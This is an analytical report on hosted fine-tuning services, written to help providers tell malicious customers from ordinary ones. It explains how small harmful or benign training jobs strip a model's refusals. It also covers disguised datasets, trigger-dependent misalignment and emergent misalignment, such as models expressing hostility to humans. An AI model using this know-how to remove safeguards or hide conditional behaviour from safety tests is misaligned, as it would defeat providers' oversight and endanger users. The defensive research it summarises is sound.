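# Telling malicious fine-tuning customers apart from ordinary ones whose training weakens a model's safety

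## What a fine-tuning service does and how training can weaken a model's safety

Fine-tuning means further training an existing AI model on a customer's own examples or reward signal. Several companies sell it as a hosted service. The customer uploads data, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then sends requests to the resulting model over the internet. In this report, the provider is the company, a job is a training run that a customer orders, and the starting model is the model before that training.

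Ordinary customers want a model that sorts documents, translates in a particular register or keeps to a fixed format. Others want a model that answers requests the starting model refuses, and some of them intend to use it for harm. Both kinds of customer can end up with the same unsafe model. A firm that only wanted a better summariser can weaken the safeguards by accident, so a provider that tests the finished model cannot necessarily tell what the firm intended.

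### Safety training and refusal

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. That goal alone doesn't make the model helpful or harmless, so developers train it further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, name the two most common methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Part of this work teaches refusal, which means declining harmful requests, such as one for working malware.

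Refusal is a learned behaviour, stored in the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) along with its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. A provider may run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, but no part of the weights is reserved for refusal and protected from later training.

Fine-tuning changes those weights. In the supervised form, each training example has a system message *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. Training looks for a change Δθ to the starting weights θ that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

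−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives to the customer's answer. The sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more probable. It covers only the requests in the customer's file, so unless the customer or the provider adds examples of refusal, it does not penalise the model for losing its tendency to refuse.

### From upload to deployment

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical fine-tuning job. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, one per line, then creates the job by specifying a starting model, the file and a training method. The starting model may come from an earlier job, in which case the new file contains only the latest of the customer's training examples.

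Training runs through the file one or more times. Each full pass is called an epoch, and after each one OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint. When training ends, OpenAI tests the model for safety and blocks deployment if it fails. A model that passes gets an ID, which the customer uses to call it like any other model.

Microsoft's service, Foundry, works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which costs less because it trains far fewer parameters than the full model has. Deploying the model is a separate step and requires a more senior role in the customer's organisation than training it does.

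Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a score. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that gives each answer a number. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, grades them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* illustrates this with a model that fills in security questionnaires. Half the score depends on whether the model picks the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half is a second model's rating of the explanation. The method can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Microsoft also offers direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses people prefer.

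The training method affects where a provider can find evidence of what a customer wants. A supervised fine-tuning file contains the full answers the customer wants the model to give. In a reinforcement learning job, the customer's aim lies largely in the grader, and the model's answers appear only once training is under way.

| Step | What the provider holds in a supervised job | What it holds in a reinforcement job |
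|---|---|---|
| Account | Customer's account and earlier jobs | The same |
| Data | Every prompt and every wanted answer | Prompts, any reference values, and the grader |
| Training | Settings, progress figures, checkpoints | The same, plus sampled answers and their scores |
| Finished model | The model itself, open to any test before release | The same |
| Use | Requests and answers, for as long as the provider keeps them | The same |

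The last row depends on the terms of service. One of OpenAI's interfaces stores a model's responses for 30 days by default.

None of this applies to a customer who has downloaded the model's weights. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, and anyone with suitable hardware can then train the model privately. No provider sees the data or tests the result, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Microsoft also offers hosted training for several open-weight models. It can inspect those jobs, but a customer it turns away can download the same model and train it elsewhere. A provider's checks are therefore most effective when the weights are closed.

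### Who offers fine-tuning now

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its timetable, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The rest can create jobs until 6 January 2027.

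Fine-tuned models shut down when the models they were trained from do. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, that date is 14 January 2027, so a model trained in the last days of the fine-tuning service will have little more than a week of ordinary use. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because OpenAI supported it only on o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

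OpenAI gave a commercial reason for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* reproduces the same passage. The passage does not mention safety, and OpenAI's public notice of 8 May gives no reason. Misuse may have played some part, but the company's statements contain no evidence of it.

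Microsoft's is the best documented of the remaining services. In May 2026 it offered supervised training on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and reinforcement training on o4-mini. It also had four open-weight models in preview, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. At the end of the month it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from private preview to general release with gated access.

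Part of that list is now out of date. Microsoft's davevoutila, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), promised existing customers that they could keep training the GPT-4o models until at least the end of September 2026. Training for GPT-4.1 was to stop when the starting model retired, though customers could use models they had already trained for another year. Microsoft listed that retirement for 14 October 2026, so it has probably stopped accepting new GPT-4.1 training jobs as well.

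Google offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, as Sawers reported in May 2026. Thinking Machines Lab entered the market in October 2025 with Tinker. Tinker's customers write their own training procedure for open-weight models, and the company supplies the machines.

### The 2023 finding

Two months after OpenAI opened its service, Qi and colleagues published a test of how fine-tuning affects refusal. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave these to a model before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their main measure was the share of answers that scored 5.

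That figure is a strict version of the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Papers often call it the attack success rate. If a model answers 33 of 330 harmful requests, its harmful compliance rate is 10%. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as an answer, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable.

Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and ran their own training of Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. Some jobs used explicitly harmful examples, while others used popular harmless collections: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

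| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The model had largely stopped refusing rather than memorised forbidden answers, since none of the test requests appeared in the training data. Ten examples were enough to undo refusal, although Microsoft tells its customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That advice may be fair for teaching a task. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the jobs did not trigger any of OpenAI's checks at the time. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples with no openly harmful text,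 and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3%.

The harmless datasets weakened safety less, but they did so in every case tested. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the number of fully harmful answers from about 18 in 330 to about 105. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgets some of its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with that safety training. The loss was also uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

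The table is weak evidence for a dividing line between harmful and harmless jobs, even though every harmful job ended at 50% or more and every harmless one below 32%. The harmful jobs made five passes over a tiny file, while the harmless ones made a single pass over a large one. The system messages also differed, which is why the same model has different "before" figures. The three harmless datasets are a small sample of what customers upload, and both models are old by now. Qi and colleagues also raised the possibility that an attacker might deliberately choose harmless data that does a lot of damage, which would raise the harmless figures and close the gap.

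### Measuring a check

The harmful compliance rate describes a model, but a provider also needs to know how well its checks work. A check is a procedure for deciding whether a job, a model or an account needs attention, and a flag is a decision that it does.

Suppose a provider tests a check on 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are known to be malicious and 980 benign. The check flags 15 of the 20 malicious jobs, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags 49 of the 980 benign jobs, a false positive rate of 5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flags every job has a perfect detection rate.

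Many checks produce a score, and the provider chooses how high it must be for a case to be flagged. Researchers often summarise such a check's performance by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random malicious case above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For example, a check might give two malicious jobs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign jobs scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one malicious and one benign job, the malicious job scores higher in five (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

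An AUROC does not depend on the threshold a provider chooses for flagging jobs. For the same five jobs, the AUROC is 0.83 whatever the threshold. If the provider flags everything above 0.7, it catches one of the two malicious jobs and flags no benign ones, while lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both malicious jobs but also flags one of the three benign jobs. A provider with many ordinary customers can tolerate only a low false positive rate, and two checks with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of malicious jobs at that rate.

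## Deciding what is to be told apart: intent, effect and the cases between

The effect of a fine-tuning job is how unsafe the trained model is, and the intent is what the customer was trying to achieve. A provider can measure the effect with the harmful compliance rate, but it has to infer the intent from what the customer says and does.

### Why effect does not settle intent

Qi and colleagues found that both harmful and harmless data can weaken refusal. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on that work, concluded that customers may compromise a model's safety unintentionally, just by using the service. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, calls such a person an "unintentional adversary". Under its definition, the training data contain nothing harmful, the training procedure is standard, and the person neither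 wants the blocked content back nor knows what the developer blocked.

Reading the customer's file helps but can mislead. *Mimicking User Data* showed that a malicious customer can alter almost any task dataset to do far more damage while the file still looks innocuous and teaches the task reasonably well. Intent can also exist without effect. A customer may try to remove the model's refusals and fail, leaving a model that passes every safety test.

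The research literature mostly classifies problems by effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors, where the bad behaviour appears only when the input meets some condition, from safety alignment drift, where the model's behaviour shifts across a broad range of inputs. A fraudster's model and an insurance company's model can both have drifted in this sense, so the classification does little to help a provider tell the two customers apart.

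### Five cases

Suppose that five customers each fine-tune a model, and the share of the provider's harmful test requests that each model answers rises from 2% to 30%. The 30% figure is close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's after training on Alpaca.

| Case | What the customer wanted | Invented customer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious removal | A model that helps with harm | A self-described marketing agency says it is training a model on "persuasive email". Its real business is stealing passwords, and it wants a model that will write the messages. |
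| Legitimate removal | A model that refuses less, for a lawful purpose | A content-moderation firm trains a model to write threats and abuse, which it needs as examples for testing its filter. |
| Carelessness | A useful model | A game studio trains a support assistant on 40,000 player chats. The provider's instructions say to check the data first, but nobody does, and several hundred chats contain threats or advice on fraud. |
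| Incidental drift | A useful model | An insurer trains a summariser on 5,000 claim reports. The file contains nothing harmful. |
| Poisoned dataset | A useful model | A medical-software company downloads a public collection of patients' questions. A stranger has added answers to harmful requests, and the company doesn't notice. |

The marketing agency and the moderation firm both practice deliberate safeguard removal, which is training intended to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Only the agency is a malicious customer, because it removes the safeguards to do harm. The insurer's case is incidental drift, an unintended loss of safety caused by training on a legitimate task.

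AI companies sometimes train their own models to refuse less. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less in legitimate security work, such as analysing compiled software for malware. It offered the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A test that only counted answers to hacking requests might well rate such a model as damaged. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

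The boundaries between the cases are not sharp. If the game studio receives a warning and uploads the same file again, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation. An employee of the moderation firm could take its model for private use. A customer may also be several people with different aims, such as an honest company and a contractor who tampered with its data.

### What computer security has learned about insiders

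Computer security has long faced a similar problem with insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, who may harm it deliberately or by mistake. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, separates negligence, accident and intentional harm, with further categories for insiders who collude with outsiders and for contractors. CISA revised its guidance in 2026, and the new version still covers malicious, negligent and unintentional conduct, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

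*Our Approach*, by the US research organisation MITRE, further divides the non-malicious group into negligent insiders, who know the risk and don't care, mistaken insiders, who make an honest error, and outsmarted insiders, who fall for an attacker's trick. The game studio, the insurer and the medical-software company fit these types fairly closely, but the moderation firm fits none of them.

Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024), in *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, reviewed 82 papers and found that taxonomies typically separate insiders by intention. They also noted that researchers have no easily available public data on insiders who were caught, which makes it hard to check whether these categories are useful in practice.

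Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the intent. Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, gave 61 MITRE employees a monitored laptop and the same research task, with up to ten hours over a week to finish it. In the benign role, employees were gathering information for an important internal team, while in the malicious role they were gathering it to take to a new employer. Neither the participants nor the person supervising them knew what the study was about.

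Participants in the malicious role searched more, downloaded whatever they could find and handed over whole documents. They handed over an average of 375 megabytes, against 69 for the benign group, whose members were more likely to select and summarise. The malicious group also split the work into more sessions and used indirect routes to documents, apparently to avoid the monitoring. These differences are encouraging, but the participants were playing roles, and the published summary compares group averages without giving the false positive rate, which a provider would need to know.

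MITRE's later work makes the task look harder. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes an experiment in which 150 employees sent internal information out of the network. Some sent it to a customer as part of their supposed job, and others sent it to a competitor. Many of their methods were visible in the logs, but *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that malicious use was difficult to distinguish from legitimate use and that many methods broke no rule. Using data from this experiment and an earlier one, the researchers also checked nearly six million sequences of suspicious activities and found only 13 that looked potentially useful, which could easily be chance given how many they checked. MITRE recommends looking for risky activities that occur together, in any order.

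A customer's conduct around a fine-tuning job can probably give the provider evidence of intent that the finished model does not, though any one sign is likely to be weak.

### Evidence about intent

Five kinds of evidence could bear on what a customer was trying to do. All of them have innocent explanations.

| Evidence | Why it might indicate malice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data unrelated to the stated task | The task may be a cover story | The customer added general conversations to preserve the model's other skills, reused an old file or described the job lazily |
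| Unsafe behaviour only under special conditions | Someone may have hidden it from safety tests | It is a side effect of mixed data, or a third party planted it |
| Repeated resubmission after rejection | The customer may be searching for a version that passes | The provider did not say which examples failed, so the customer can only edit and try again |
| Harmful requests in later use | The customer may be using the model as planned | The customer is testing its own product, the requests come from its users, or someone stole its access key |
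| Reaction to a warning | The customer disappears, or gives an account that does not fit the data | The person who built the dataset has left, or a confidentiality agreement prevents a full answer |

Recent experiments suggest that behaviour appearing only under special conditions, which can look like the most damning evidence, is a weaker sign of deliberate concealment than it seems. Training on insecure computer code alone can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system message told it to format its answers as a piece of Python code, a model whose training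 file was one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

The formatting instruction worked as a trigger because it resembled part of the training data, although the file contained no trigger as such. A software company with bad code in its archive could produce a model like this without knowing it. Trying to repair the damage can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It then passed the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the formatting instruction was added. These tests used open-ended questions rather than requests for harmful help, so they don't show how often a model's refusals come to depend on a trigger.

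A provider may learn more from a resubmission if it compares the versions. An honest customer who learns which examples failed would normally delete them. A customer who keeps the content and changes only its appearance is harder to excuse. A reaction to a warning is much easier to fake, since a malicious customer can write a convincing apology.

How a customer later uses the model is the most direct evidence, but it is available only after release and is often ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone repairing the software or from someone planning to break into it. The weight each of these signs deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among malicious customers than among others.

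### What published detectors measure

Researchers rarely test whether a detector can recognise intent. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), work on harmful fine-tuning tends to report how harmful the trained model's replies are and how well it does its task. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) scored their detector on eight attacks and five benign jobs, and its instructions covered refusals and harm rather than the customer's purpose. *CANARY* (2026) looks for traces of harmful training in a model's internal activity, but those traces could come from an attacker, a careless customer or a poisoned dataset. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a trained model's output with the starting model's. It produced few false positives on clean models, but the paper acknowledges that benign changes are hard to distinguish from those caused by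 poisoning.

A detector may score well on such a test without measuring intent. For example, a detector could simply report each model's harmful compliance rate. If the benign models in the test are all still at 2%, it ranks the marketing agency's model, at 30%, above all of them and gets a perfect AUROC of 1. But it gives all five customers in the table the same score, so its AUROC for picking out the agency among them is 0.5 (counting ties as half, as is usual), no better than guessing. To test for intent, researchers would have to compare unsafe models with one another and know why each customer had trained theirs.

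Even the label "benign" can depend on effect. One of the five jobs that Egler and colleagues labelled benign trained GPT-4o on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for teaching. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset, 7.1% of the model's answers were misaligned if the question came with a similar classroom explanation, and almost none otherwise. The stated purpose was the same for GPT-4o, but the figure with the explanation was only 0.3%, so the label is reasonable for the model that Egler and colleagues used.

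### Which decisions need a finding about intent

To withhold deployment, a provider needs to find only that the training weakened the model's safety, whatever the customer intended. The insurer's good faith doesn't make its model safer to release, because the insurer's users or anyone who stole the access key could misuse it. A mistaken refusal is also relatively easy to correct, since the insurer can change its data and train again.

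Releasing the moderation firm's model is harder to justify. The provider already knows that the model is unsafe by its usual standard, so it needs positive evidence that the purpose is legitimate and that the firm can keep the model under control. If that evidence is missing, the provider can withhold the model without accusing the firm of anything.

A ban applies to the customer rather than to one model, so it rests on a prediction that the customer's next job will be dangerous too. Malicious intent is the main reason to expect that. The insurer has good reason to fix the problem once it learns of it, while the marketing agency is motivated to try again. If the agency's training fails and its model passes the safety tests, there is no unsafe model to withhold, but strong evidence of what the agency was attempting could still justify closing its account.

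A provider could avoid judging intent by writing terms that let it ban anyone who produces an unsafe model. Those terms would be simpler to enforce, but the insurer would lose its access for training on its own claim reports, while the agency might just open another account. Some existing rules do refer to intent. The cyber abuse policy in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* covers dual-use activities "carried out with malicious intent". To enforce that part of the policy, OpenAI has to establish the intent as well as the activity.

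A provider needs the strongest finding before it reports a customer to the authorities, because it is accusing a named customer of wrongdoing and cannot easily take the accusation back.

To call a customer careless, the provider has to establish what the customer knew. If the game studio had read the instructions and ignored them, the provider could reasonably demand a cleaned file, and close the account if the studio kept ignoring the instructions, without claiming that the studio meant harm. The medical-software company needs help finding the planted examples. MITRE warns that when organisations treat mistaken or outsmarted employees as negligent, those employees are more likely to feel helpless and stop paying attention to security. MITRE gives no figures, but a customer who reports a poisoned dataset and is reprimanded may well not report the next one.

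## Measuring how much safety ordinary training costs

To interpret a harmful compliance rate of 30% after training, a provider needs to know what rate harmless jobs of the same kind usually produce. The insurer's model is ordinary if most summarisers trained on claim reports end up near 30%, but its result needs an explanation if they stay near 2%. Published measurements range from no loss of refusal to almost complete loss, and much of that variation comes from things a provider can observe, such as the starting model, the task and the training settings.

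### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's error on the customer's examples. Call that error L_task, and call the error on a set of proper refusals L_safe. The gradient of an error, written ∇L, is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_task. To a first approximation, the same step changes the safety error by

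ΔL_safe ≈ −η (∇L_safe · ∇L_task)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the safety error falls along with the task error. The product is negative when they point in opposing directions, which researchers call gradient conflict, and learning the task then makes refusal worse. If gradient conflict fully explained the loss of safety, a provider could protect a model by removing the conflicting examples.

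Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. One copy, which had been trained on 256 extra safety examples, answered none of the harmful test requests. Training it on 100 random examples from Alpaca raised that rate to 83.0%, while training it on the 100 least conflicting examples instead raised it to 54.2%. For the model as Meta released it, the rates after training were 76.2% and 52.7%. Across six such comparisons, which used two ways of ranking the examples, the rate after training on the least conflicting ones was always at least 52%, and in one comparison it was higher than after training on random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but choosing the least conflicting examples does not prevent the loss.

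Guo and colleagues attribute the rest to general drift. Any training changes the weights, and refusal seems to depend on a small part of the computation near the model's output, where a slight change can do a lot of damage. On this account, the trained model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. Ten safety examples brought the harmful compliance rate back to 0% after a 100-example job, which would be surprising if training had erased the model's representation of harm.

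The researchers also copied the internal state of the final layer from the original model into the trained one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weaker than it looks because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal whatever had gone wrong in the earlier layers.

The weights probably drift further when the model has more to learn. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those answers. It lost much less safety than when they trained it on the original answers, and with Dolly it became slightly safer after the first epoch. The training procedure was the same, so most of the safety loss must have come from the new content.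 A customer who wants an unusual style or format may therefore lose more safety than one whose task is close to what the model already does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful data and recorded the direction in which its weights had moved, d = θ_harmful − θ₀. Then, at each step t of a harmless job, they measured how far the weights had travelled in that direction:

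p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · d / |d|

The distance grew steadily in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 5,000 Dolly examples, it rose from 0 to about 6 while the model's safety score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0. The distance then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. Apparently the model could move a certain distance with little loss of safety, after which its safety fell quickly. Llama-3.1-8B's score declined more evenly on Alpaca, so not every model has such a sudden drop. For models that do, a good safety result at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

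Wang, Zhang and colleagues made their harmful model by supervised training, the same method used in the harmless jobs, so some of the shared movement may be an effect of supervised training itself. The steady growth of p therefore doesn't prove that harmless examples teach harm.

### Harmless requests that the model used to refuse

Safety-trained models also refuse some harmless requests, often because the wording sounds alarming. A customer whose examples answer such requests is training the model to comply where it used to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can also make the model comply with harmful requests that are not in the training data.

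Researchers trained three small open models on harmless answers to harmless requests, many of which the starting model tended to refuse. A judge model scored the trained models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average scores ranged from 1.9 to 2.8, depending on the model and the test. Training on ordinary harmless data gave averages of 1.0 to 1.7, and training on openly harmful data gave 3.2 to 4.7.

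The more refusals the training overrode, the more safety the model lost. In a comparison of datasets with identical answers, the average score was 1.07 when the starting model had refused 6% of the training requests, and 2.03 when it had refused 88%. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran each version only once. They also found datasets that the starting model refused very often but which hardly affected its safety, so a high initial refusal rate suggests a loss of safety but doesn't reliably predict one.

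The same situation is likely to arise naturally in some professions, although the study did not use professional data. A poisons helpline needs to know the dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous. A security team needs to know what a piece of malware does inside a network, and a defence lawyer may need a plain account of how an alleged money-laundering scheme worked. Someone planning harm could send the same requests, so a cautious model may refuse all three. A customer may pay for fine-tuning because of those refusals, and its training file will then contain many answers to requests that the starting model refused. The helpline could unintentionally end up with a model that explains how to poison someone.

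### How large the loss is

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison across tasks. It trained four small open models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, always using one epoch of LoRA, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in that average in percentage points.

| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medical | Legal |
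|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 trained models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The loss cannot be predicted from the task or the model alone. The same coding data barely changed Qwen3-4B's refusal rate but left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Medical and legal training reduced refusals less than general instruction training did on the same models, so these figures give no sign that professional data are unusually damaging. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance.

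Even maths training may not always have a mild effect on safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation" in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, while Seth and colleagues found a loss of 2.8 points after maths training on the same model. Differences in settings or in the safety tests could explain the disagreement. Either way, a provider can't assume that a paper's figure for maths training applies to its own service.

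A provider that runs only one safety test can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which test it picks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another such collection.

General tests can also miss damage in the customer's own field. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its responses that cited attributes such as sex or religion to justify a lending decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The starting model was already poor on that test, so the customer's training explains only part of the final rate. In their medical case, a customer who checked only the quality of the medical answers would have missed a drop in general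 safety. After training on 8,000 patient consultations, the model scored almost as well on medical exam questions as before (50.6% against 52.5%), but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

Training a model for professional use does not always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

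The highest figure for harmless data comes from a model that takes speech as input. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) deliberately selected the quarter of a collection of spoken questions and answers that was closest in meaning to harmful requests. Training Kimi-Audio on that quarter raised its harmful compliance rate on AdvBench from 4.6% to 87.1%. Training on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%, and training on a random half lowered it to 2.9%. On a second set of harmful requests, the rate for the model trained on the selected quarter rose only from 14.2% to 26.3%. The 87.1% figure is therefore a worst case for one model on one test, and a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see.

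The form of the data also mattered. Roh and colleagues trained another model, Audio Flamingo 3, on the same questions and answers, once as speech and once as transcripts. Training on speech raised harmful compliance from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts lowered it from 7.7% to 2.1%.

### How data, learning rate and epochs change the loss

Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, by training Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca data for five epochs with each method. They also evaluated the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

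| Training | Harmful compliance rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The full fine-tuning jobs badly damaged the models' general knowledge, and after 5,000 examples the model was close to guessing. Few customers would accept such a model. The comparison of conflicting and random examples also used 100-example jobs with very high harmful compliance, so its 83% and 54% figures are better evidence of how training weakens safety than of how much safety a normal job loses. The LoRA results are closer to what a provider would see, since Microsoft's service uses LoRA. They also show that a small job can be harmless even when a larger one on the same kind of data is not.

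The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked examples from Dolly, a public dataset that researchers routinely treat as benign, by estimated risk and trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 at a time. The harmful compliance rate was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group and 2.5% after training on the safest. In a separate test, increasing the amount of Alpaca data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples lowered the model's safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

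The learning rate, η in the formula above, sets the size of each change to the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 to observe a smooth decline in safety, and 0.00005 to induce a larger decline. In a full fine-tuning job at the lower rate, even the riskiest examples raised harmful compliance only to 10.7%. Guo and colleagues used the higher rate for their full fine-tuning jobs, which may explain part of the difference in results, although they also used other data and tests.

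The evidence on how the number of epochs affects harmfulness is mixed. In all four combinations of model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tested, harmfulness rose with further epochs or stayed at its new, higher level. They note that Qi and colleagues reported a small decrease between one epoch and five, and that another group found a general increase. A provider should probably match the number of epochs when comparing models rather than apply a fixed correction for it.

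Safety still varies between otherwise identical training jobs. Fraser and colleagues repeated each job five times, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order in which the model sees the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs answered as few as 73% or as many as 82% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. A nine-point difference between two customers' models may therefore come from the seed rather than from anything the customers did.

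### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Most of the safety losses described so far are failures to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad behaviour in one narrow subject can also make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues observed this in experiments with insecure code. Some models trained on such code have expressed hostility to humans, and Roh and colleagues cite a rate of up to 50% for misaligned behaviour.

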